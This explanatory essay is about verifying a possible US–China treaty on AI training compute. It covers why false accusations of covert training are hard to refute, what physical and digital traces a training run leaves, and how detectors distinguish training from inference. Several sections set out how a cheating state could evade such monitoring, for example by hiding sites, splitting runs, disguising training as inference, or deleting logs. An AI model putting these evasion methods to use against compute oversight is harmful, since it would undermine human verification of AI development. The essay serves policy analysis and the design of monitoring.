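# Why false claims of covert AI training are cheap to make and hard to refute

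## What is covert AI training, and why is it easier to allege than to disprove?

Covert AI training means secretly training an AI model when an international agreement forbids that training or requires a state to declare it. No such agreement is in force at the end of 2026, but researchers have drafted one. Any such treaty would face a problem familiar from arms control, in which someone who works, or claims to work, inside a laboratory accuses a country of cheating and the country denies it. The accusation is an insider allegation, and it may well be true. If a rival state invented it, or passed it on knowing it to be false, it is a planted allegation.

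### What a treaty would limit

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. The chips pass a batch of data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, change the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch, often for weeks. When the run ends, the developer can copy the weights and use the model to answer questions. This use, called inference, can run on the same chips.

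The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a run, get a licence for it, or not carry it out at all.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already carried out. They also concede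 that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms will let developers get more out of the same number of FLOP over time.

By rough arithmetic, a forbidden training run could be quite small. The H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity, delivers on the order of 10^15 FLOP per second in training, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, which cost around half a million dollars in 2025, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they could cross the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, unmonitored, in about a week.

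The draft puts an Executive Council of the United States and China in charge of verification, with a technical body under it. Intelligence agencies and police would find the chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. The draft also uses whistleblowers to find hidden chips and police research. Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, likewise expects technical checks to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The company builds verification hardware and has an obvious interest in technical checks, but it does not propose relying on them alone. Under either model, a treaty body would have to listen to insiders, so it could not deal with planted allegations by ignoring all insiders.

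### What states have agreed by the end of 2026

Nothing like this binds any state, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to pace the development of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter left the mechanisms undefined, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank wants Washington and Beijing to talk about pacing, but it told its readers not to expect a treaty. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

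The United States has a voluntary framework for the most advanced AI models under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The government has not published the framework, which the Center for American Progress describes as a licensing system in all but name. The restrictions the think tank reports apply to the release of finished models, not to training compute, and the framework exempts open-weight Chinese models. Before the September talks with China, the US government also suggested that AI labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. As reported, that proposal does not limit training compute either.

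In May, the leaders of the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round had taken place by 24 September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Two days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The September summit also produced a channel through which each government can alert the other to dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The channel imposes no rules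 on either government, so it gives no one grounds to allege a breach.

The November meeting took place in Shenzhen on the 19th and produced few results. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, the Chinese account mentioned greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge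 of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Earlier that week he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The guardrails may include a limit on training, but there is no public sign of one. The two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

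So no insider can yet accuse a state of breaking an AI treaty, and what follows about such accusations concerns a possible future treaty. Researchers are already working on how to verify one. Five days after Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation in AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in which Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the two countries could turn general goals into concrete claims that can be checked. They discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing. Their premise that verification works on concrete claims matters for false accusations, because an accuser doesn't have to make a concrete claim.

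### Hidden chips and hidden runs

An insider could accuse the state of having an undeclared cluster, meaning a group of AI chips whose existence or location it has hidden from the treaty body. The insider could instead accuse it of undeclared use, meaning it has secretly used known chips for a forbidden training run.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility is a violation whatever the chips are computing, so an allegation of an undeclared cluster is about physical objects. If the accuser names a warehouse, the accused can open it for inspection. The accuser may reply that trucks emptied it last week, but then the question is where the chips went, and chips have manufacturers, buyers and serial numbers that can help trace them. If the accuser names no place, the accused has to account for every chip the country ever made or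 bought. How hard that is depends mostly on how many chips changed hands before anyone began counting them.

Letting inspectors see the chips does not answer a charge of undeclared use, because the dispute is over what the chips computed, say, last March. One claim that Amodo says verifiers might want to check is that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training. A state may be able to show this for March if monitoring was already in place then. Otherwise, it has to produce its own records and persuade others to believe them. It would also have to attempt compute accounting, which means showing that the declared work adds up to all the work the chips could have done.

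Ruling out a covert training run requires precise accounting of compute. Ten thousand H100s running for a year could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would use roughly a third of one percent of their capacity, far less than is lost to ordinary idle time.

### Why the denial is harder than the charge

One good piece of evidence, such as an authentic log, is enough to prove that a forbidden training run took place, but proving that none took place requires evidence about every site over the whole period. Suppose a country has 200 data centers and the treaty has been in force for 24 months. The country would have to account for 4,800 combinations of site and month, and accounting for 4,799 of them would still not rule out a run. The accused state also supplies the list of data centers, and the accuser can always say that it is incomplete.

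A claim of covert training is easier to disprove when it is specific, because each detail that makes it sound like an insider's account also gives the accused something to check. Suppose an engineer says that his government trained a model above 10^24 FLOP at a named data center, from 1 to 10 March, on 500 H100s. The government might be able to show that the building had no electricity until April, or that a foreign customer was renting those chips in those weeks and still has the results. The claim also fails on arithmetic, since 500 chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second for ten days would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and even at twice that speed they would fall short of 10^24.

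Now suppose that the engineer says only that the government carried out a forbidden run in the past two years at an undeclared site. Inspectors have no particular building to visit and no dates to check against records. If they visit ten sites and find nothing, the accuser can say that the run took place at an eleventh. An accuser whose detailed story has been disproved can also fall back on this vaguer one by saying that the source misremembered the month or the building, though the accuser loses some credibility by doing so.

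A treaty body can't dismiss an accusation just because it is vague, since honest people make vague accusations too. A technician may have overheard something without learning where it happened, and a government may withhold the location to protect its source.

"Disprove" is in any case too strong a word for what an accused state needs. It needs other governments to think the run improbable, and a search that finds nothing does make it less probable, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Say that outsiders give the charge a probability p before any inspection. Let d be the probability that inspectors would find traces if the run had happened, and assume that they never find traces of a run that did not. When they come back with nothing, the probability falls to

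p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the initial probability p that a state is secretly training a model is 30%, a search that would catch nine runs in ten and finds nothing lowers it to about 4%, which most governments could accept. A search that would catch only three in ten lowers it to 23%, so the state remains under suspicion even after allowing the search. Under any treaty, including a ban on nerve gas, finding one violation proves the accusation, but finding none doesn't disprove it. So if accusations of covert AI training are unusually hard to disprove, it must be because d, the chance that a search would catch a run, is unusually low.

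### From weak refutation to planted allegations

The case that AI is special has three premises, each a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong:

- Training leaves little residue, that is, few traces that anyone can still examine after the run has ended.
- Data centers are dual-use. The same building can train a forbidden model, serve a lawful one or do a weather forecast, so seeing it does not reveal which.
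- Nobody can prove what a set of chips computed in the past.

If all of this is true, an accused state has little to show inspectors, d stays low, and a false charge remains unresolved for years. This suggests that a planted allegation is a more effective weapon against a party to an AI treaty than against a party to a nuclear or chemical one. A rival could use it to stall negotiations, demand to inspect a competitor's best data centers, or excuse its own departure from the treaty.

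Someone who grants the premises can still dispute that step. On one view, the asymmetry invites fabrication, because a false charge is very easy to make and the accused can never quite clear itself. On the opposing view, governments soon stop believing claims that are so easy to make, and fabricating them no longer works. The disagreement is largely about p. If everyone knows that anybody could have made up the charge, hearing it should hardly raise p, and a weak search then leaves only a small suspicion.

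## What traces does a large training run leave, and how long do they last?

The chance that a search would catch a past training run depends on what the run leaves behind. A nuclear or chemical weapons programme can contaminate soil and walls, and inspectors can take samples years later. Computation leaves no such contamination, but a large run also needs a building, a lot of electricity, thousands of expensive chips and people to look after them. The claim that a run leaves little residue therefore needs to be checked separately for each of these.

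### A month on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer does a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, on 100,000 H100s. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so assume each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, less than half its rated speed. Together they do 4 × 10^19 per second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

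The chips alone draw about 70 MW. The rest of the servers and the network bring the total to around 150 MW, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, gives a rule of thumb in its *FAQ* that a data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, which would make the total 140 MW. Both totals assume full load, which equipment rarely sustains for a month, so 130 MW is a fair average. Over 29 days that comes to about 90 GWh, enough to supply New York City at peak demand for eight hours.

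| Trace | Who can observe it | Does it outlast the run? | Can the operator delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and cooling equipment | Anyone who buys satellite images | Yes, for years | It can demolish the building, but others keep the old images |
| Electricity use | The utility, and anyone with access to its records | Only in meter records | Not if the utility is independent; a state may control it |
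| Heat | Anyone who takes a thermal image during the run | Only in such images | No |
| Chip purchases | Sellers, shippers, customs officers, analysts | Yes | Only its own copies of the paperwork |
| Network traffic | Mostly the operator alone | Only if someone recorded it | Yes, and it can keep the traffic inside the site |
| Logs | The operator, and anyone it admits or fails to keep out | As long as the operator keeps them | Yes |
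| Saved copies of the model | The same people | As long as the operator keeps them | Yes, but it then loses the model |
| Staff | Colleagues, interviewers, spies | Yes, though memories fade | No, though it can pay or threaten people to keep quiet |
| Abilities of the finished model | Whoever gets to use it | Yes | It can keep the model to itself |

### Finding the building

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI finds and measures data centers from this equipment. At the end of November 2026, its public database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, the power that goes to the computing equipment.

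According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers begin with company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then look for the site in satellite images. Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers from above, so they look for a combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and work back to the computing equipment:

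IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Researchers estimate a data center's power capacity from its cooling towers, allowing for the heat that lights and power supplies give off. They check the estimates against local permits where they can get them. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit.

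Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a 150 MW site, that range is about 107 to 210 MW. This is easily accurate enough to distinguish the site from a 15 MW one, but a 40 MW error is enough to power more than 25,000 H100s. Epoch AI has also made larger errors. It first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because it mistook the site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

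Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database opened 13 months earlier with 13 American sites and about 15% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). This tripling suggests that researchers' time has been the main limit on coverage so far. But the 46% figure doesn't measure the chance that Epoch AI would find a secret site, because its search mostly starts from sites that somebody has already mentioned. Companies usually have reasons to announce a large data center, whereas a state that was cheating would keep it secret.

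Some sites are also hard to measure once found. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. It also warns that its database is missing many data centers below 100 MW.

Still, outsiders can estimate the capacity of a site about as large as the one in the example, even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. The estimate draws on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and what the researchers know about the chips available to Huawei.

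Satellite images show a data center's construction much better than what happens there afterwards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025, the company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month showed that it had not finished laying the foundations. That same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which had permits for 15. Once a site is finished, there may be little to see except parked cars. Space agencies and commercial firms archive satellite images, so an operator cannot erase the evidence of a data center by tearing it down.

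Heat can show whether a finished site is working. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine in Texas with 3.5 m pixels, as Space.com reported in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. A similar image could show that the 100,000 chips were busy on a particular night, but not whether they were training a model. A satellite would have to take the image during the run, because the heat disperses once the chips stop.

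### Small sites and hidden sites

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, estimate that outsiders can spot data centers down to roughly 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A 10 MW data center fits on about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. Data centers not much smaller than this have ordinary cooling equipment.

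The evidence for that figure is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit might be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

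The table below combines their descriptions of smaller sites and their rule of about 1 kW per chip with the speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second assumed above. The 130 MW in the example includes somewhat more power per chip for networking and cooling.

| Chips (H100s) | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Large cooling plant, generators, a substation |
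| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 3 days | Cooling towers on an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9.5 months | A 12 m container with ordinary air conditioning |

How many traces a violation leaves depends heavily on where the treaty sets its threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year requires a site that is hard to miss. The draft treaty would ban runs at 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand chips in an unremarkable building can reach in a month. An accuser who alleges a small run can therefore point to far more buildings.

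Electricity records are of limited help in finding a training run. A utility could pick out possible data centers because, unlike most commercial buildings, they draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and there are many data centers to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation, and an operator can avoid the utility by generating its own power.

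All this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tries to hide a site, outsiders can't fully rule out a cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one at the upper end difficult to hide.

Teague and colleagues considered an exotic version of this, in which a state puts 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The heat would be easy to hide. Suppose the cluster releases 200 MW into water flowing past a strip 100 m wide, and the heat mixes through a layer 10 m deep. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, so a current of 0.17 m per second is enough to keep the rise below 0.3°C, which is within the sea's normal variation. Construction would be much harder to hide. They estimate that only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and that perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the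 power cables such a site needs. Analysts can track these ships, and repairs would bring ships back repeatedly. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would find it much easier to use a mine or a building disguised as an ordinary factory, with equipment arriving in normal shipments.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that suppliers' records could reveal a hidden data center, because data centers need many specialised components besides chips. These records might expose a site that satellite images miss, and the operator can't delete them because other companies hold them. But the paper also cautions that a well-hidden site with strong operational security would be difficult to find.

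### Chips with no known owner

Another way to look for a hidden cluster is to track the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret buildings. Chip production depends on a narrow supply chain that a treaty body could monitor. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to find.

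Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's estimates, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, with no breakdown by company, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. These counts are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. A million H100-equivalents would fill ten clusters of the size in the example.

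These chips have been "traced" only in a loose sense. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the researchers infer ownership from chip sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nobody has followed individual chips by serial number, and the estimates cover who owns the chips but not where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI's estimate of Google's stock of its own TPU chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million spread is larger than the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, so some of the "missing" chips may not exist and may only reflect errors in the estimates.

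Suppose a rival accuses an innocent state of hiding 100,000 chips and points out that a million are unaccounted for worldwide. The state cannot produce the chips because it doesn't have them. It can open its purchase records, but the accusation is about chips that aren't in those records. The chips' actual owners could settle the matter, but most of them are in other countries, and they have no particular reason to come forward.

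Smuggling makes chips harder to account for. Epoch AI's figures leave out smuggled chips, but it cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, with significant uncertainty. If private companies bought them, the Chinese government might not know where they all are. Inspectors could then find undeclared chips even if the government had hidden nothing.

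The untraced chips are weak evidence against any particular state, however, because they would be untraced whether or not that state had cheated. The same figures also limit what an accuser can plausibly claim, since a secret cluster of three million H100-equivalents would need more chips than anyone thinks are missing. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend, the untraced stock would stop growing and would gradually shrink as older chips wore out.

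### What only insiders can see

The best public record of problems during a large training run comes from Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Teague and colleagues recount that Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Not all of these need a person to fix them, but many common repairs are manual, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector or cleaning dust off a fibre cable.

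A run of this size has witnesses. Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people involved in a large site. The operator can't erase what they remember, but few of them would know the relevant details. A technician who replaces cables all March knows that the cluster was busy, but may not know whether it was training a model or how many FLOP the job used. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so they have fewer witnesses. Outsiders know how long Meta's run took and how many chips it used because Meta published those figures.

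Outsiders can learn little from the network traffic of a training run at a single site. The chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they do so over the site's internal network. Traffic in and out of the site is modest and intermittent, such as a download of training data, and an operator can eliminate even this by disconnecting the training network from the outside world. If a run were spread over several distant sites, they would have to exchange updates over long-distance links, and someone outside might notice the volume of traffic even if encryption hid its content.

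Logs are the most direct record of the computation. Software on a training cluster typically records which job ran on which chips, when it started and stopped, how fast it ran and how the model's error changed. A complete and accurate set of logs would settle most accusations, but the operator holds the logs and can delete or edit them. Companies also delete old logs to save space, so missing logs are weak evidence of guilt.

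Developers also save copies of the model at intervals during training, so that they can restart after a failure. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 GB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state that had broken the treaty to get this model would hide the final copy rather than delete it, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find it without a tip. Finding it would prove that somebody had trained a large model, but the file might not show when, where or with how much computation.

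A finished model's abilities last as long as the model does, and other countries can observe them if the state that trained it uses it openly. If a country with no declared large runs released a model that matched the best in the world, suspicion would be reasonable, but the release would not prove a covert large run. The country might have stolen the weights or found a way to get the same abilities from fewer FLOP. A state can also hide these abilities by using the model in secret. Asking to test the model doesn't solve this, because it is hard to ensure that evaluators test the correct one, which Scher and Thiergart name as one of the main difficulties.

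### A year later

Suppose inspectors arrive a year after the run of 10^26 FLOP. If the state built a secret site for it, the halls, substation and cooling plant are probably still there, and under a treaty like the draft, undeclared chips are a violation whatever they were used for. If the state has emptied the building, there are still archived images, suppliers' records, the people who built and ran the site, and 100,000 chips that have to be somewhere. The claim that AI violations leave little evidence is therefore wrong for a secret site at this scale.

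Now suppose that the state used a declared data center for the forbidden run and spent the rest of the year on lawful work. The building would look the same as if the chips had spent that month answering users' questions, the utility's records might show the same 90 GWh, and the chip purchases were legal. None of this would help an inspector detect the run. The logs, the saved copies of the model and a few people's memories would be different if the run took place. But the operator controls the logs and the saved copies, and an innocent operator that deleted old logs to save space would have no more to show inspectors than a guilty one that deleted them to hide the run.

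## Why does seeing a data center not reveal what it is used for?

An operator can switch a data center from one job to another by loading different software. In a single week, a cluster of H100s could train a model that reads X-rays, run a chatbot, simulate a storm and sort satellite photographs for an army. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), contrast such hardware with sarin, a nerve gas that has no civilian use. Finding sarin in a warehouse is enough to establish a violation, whereas inspectors who find a declared cluster still have to ask what it has been computing.

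A compute threshold doesn't separate military from civilian work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an army could run storm simulations of any size, but a hospital could not train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would need to know whether each job was training and, if so, how many total FLOP it used.

### What power, wiring and memory reveal

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, reports that training and inference need comparable amounts of power but draw it in different patterns. In training, thousands of chips run at or near full power for days or months. When many of them pause together, the facility's power can fall to 20–25% of its maximum within seconds and recover just as quickly. At the 150 MW site in the earlier example, the drop would exceed 110 MW. Power use in inference varies randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power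 Profiles* (2026) cites a study which found that a training cluster leaves only about 3% of its power supply spare because its servers peak at the same time, while an inference cluster leaves about 21%.

A meter outside the building could in principle pick up the regular rise and fall that a large training run causes in a data center's total power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector for this pattern and estimates what it would cost an operator to hide it. The paper tests the detector only on simulated measurements, so how well it would work on a real site is unknown.

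Running training and user queries in the same data center makes their power patterns harder to tell apart. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center in which training jobs use whatever chips the queries leave free. The mixture smooths total power demand, although short, sharp changes remain. Operators have a commercial reason to work this way, since idle chips earn nothing, so a smooth power curve is not evidence that they are hiding training.

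Measurements inside the building are more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI program. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The weight-update step was especially easy to recognise. They also recorded 680 traces of training that they had tried to disguise as inference in four ways.

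Software that is 97% accurate could still produce many false alarms. If it misjudged 3% of ordinary inference at a site with 10,000 chips, about 300 chips would look suspicious in any five-second window. Averaging over many windows would remove random errors but not those caused by a legitimate program that resembles training, and a rival could present those errors as evidence of covert training.

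Chips also produce telemetry, a stream of readings about their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) classifies workloads using readings that do not slow the chip down. Its dataset covers 152 workloads, including 59 training programs that the researchers disguised as inference or non-AI work. An earlier method, WAVE, used more detailed readings to identify inference with 87–93% accuracy, but made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. Telemetry also comes from the accused state's own equipment, so an accuser can claim that the state altered the readings unless secure hardware protects them.

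The wiring between chips shows only what a cluster could be used for. A cloud customer who wants thousands of chips joined by a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). But operators also split large models across connected chips to answer queries, and the wiring stays the same when a cluster switches between training and answering queries.

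Scher and Thiergart considered numerical precision and chip memory as two other signs of training. Precision is unreliable because training doesn't necessarily need more precise numbers than inference, and Inflection AI was already training a large model with 8-bit numbers in 2023. Memory is more promising because training repeatedly changes the weights, while inference leaves them unchanged. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this method as medium and thought it could be ready within three years. However, a device with access to that memory might also be able to copy the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

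Even a perfect classifier would leave the size of a training run uncertain. Scher and Thiergart warn that apparently unrelated cloud customers may all be working for one actor who has split a large run into pieces. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this kind of evasion as an unsolved problem, along with operators adding noise to their computing. Classifiers also need updating as chips and algorithms change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas inspection procedures for chemical weapons from 1997 still largely work.

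### Training that looks like ordinary use

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model learns from its own attempts. It might write sixteen answers to a maths problem. A program then checks which are correct, and the developer adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely. The model tries more problems with the new weights. Writing the answers is inference, the same work that the chips do for a paying user, and it can take more computing than adjusting the weights.

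The chips that write answers during training could be in a different building from the chips that update the weights, because the first group only needs to fetch new weights from time to time and send back text. A sensor attached to the first group would correctly classify its work as inference.

Suppose a training run uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 80% of it for writing answers. The weight updates then take only 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors who counted only the updates would approve a run that used twice the draft treaty's limit.

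A treaty could also count the FLOP used to generate answers, but inspectors would then have to find out whether those answers were used for training. A company might save its chatbot's conversations and train on them a month later. An accuser could describe almost any large inference service as part of a covert training run, and the service's power records would be consistent with the accusation.

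Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra inference without a new training run. A limit on training compute doesn't capture those gains.

### Silos, fermenters and AI clusters

Arms control has faced dual-use technology before. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that its effect on a treaty depends on two variables:

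- **Distinguishability** is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It is low if the two versions look alike, come from the same development process and appear in similar places, or if a state can quickly convert one into the other.
- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is high if the technology is cheap and has many uses.

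Inspectors need to see more to detect a violation when distinguishability is low, and what they see is more likely to expose unrelated secrets when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect agreements to fail there.

Long-range missiles show how a military technology can become easier to distinguish from its civilian counterpart. In 1964, the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on these missiles while the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman, discussed below, attribute this more to better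 satellites than to the separation of missiles from space rockets.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | High | Low | Treaties, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel production | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical plants | Low | Low in the military, high in industry | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
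| Fermenters and other biotechnology since 1953 | Low | Low in the military, high in industry | Treaty without a verification system |
| AI clusters | Low | High and rising | No treaty yet |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. An AI cluster does badly on every test of distinguishability because permitted and forbidden work use the same chips and buildings, and switching between them takes only new software. But their forecast is about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code. A treaty on training runs concerns the amount of computation, which requires large numbers of physical chips.

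Daley places AI clusters "uneasily" between silos and fermenters. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and a cluster also has many uses. But a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is also a large industrial installation with a concentrated supply chain. At the 2025 price of roughly $30,000 per chip, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, which few organisations can afford. A thousand-chip cluster doing a 10^24 FLOP run is closer to a fermenter, because it fits in an ordinary building.

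The dead zone is also a weaker prediction than its name suggests. Only five of Vaynman and Volpe's 29 cases fall in it. They excluded technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so AI chips are not in their data. Vaynman and Volpe also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings on both variables, yet only the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections, so something other than those variables must explain the difference. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. AI companies could do the same, although military use of the same data centers would make this harder.

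### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this conflict between transparency and security. Let t be the probability that monitoring catches a violation. It has to be at least some value t_min, or cheating pays. But better monitoring also reveals the monitored state's weaknesses. Above some value t_max, the other side has learned so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if

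t_min ≤ t_max.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the upper limit would disappear. In the model, the two states could then always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring never falsely indicates that a state has committed a violation. They say a modest number of false alarms would not change their results much, but more would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. A rival can cause a false alarm deliberately by planting an allegation.

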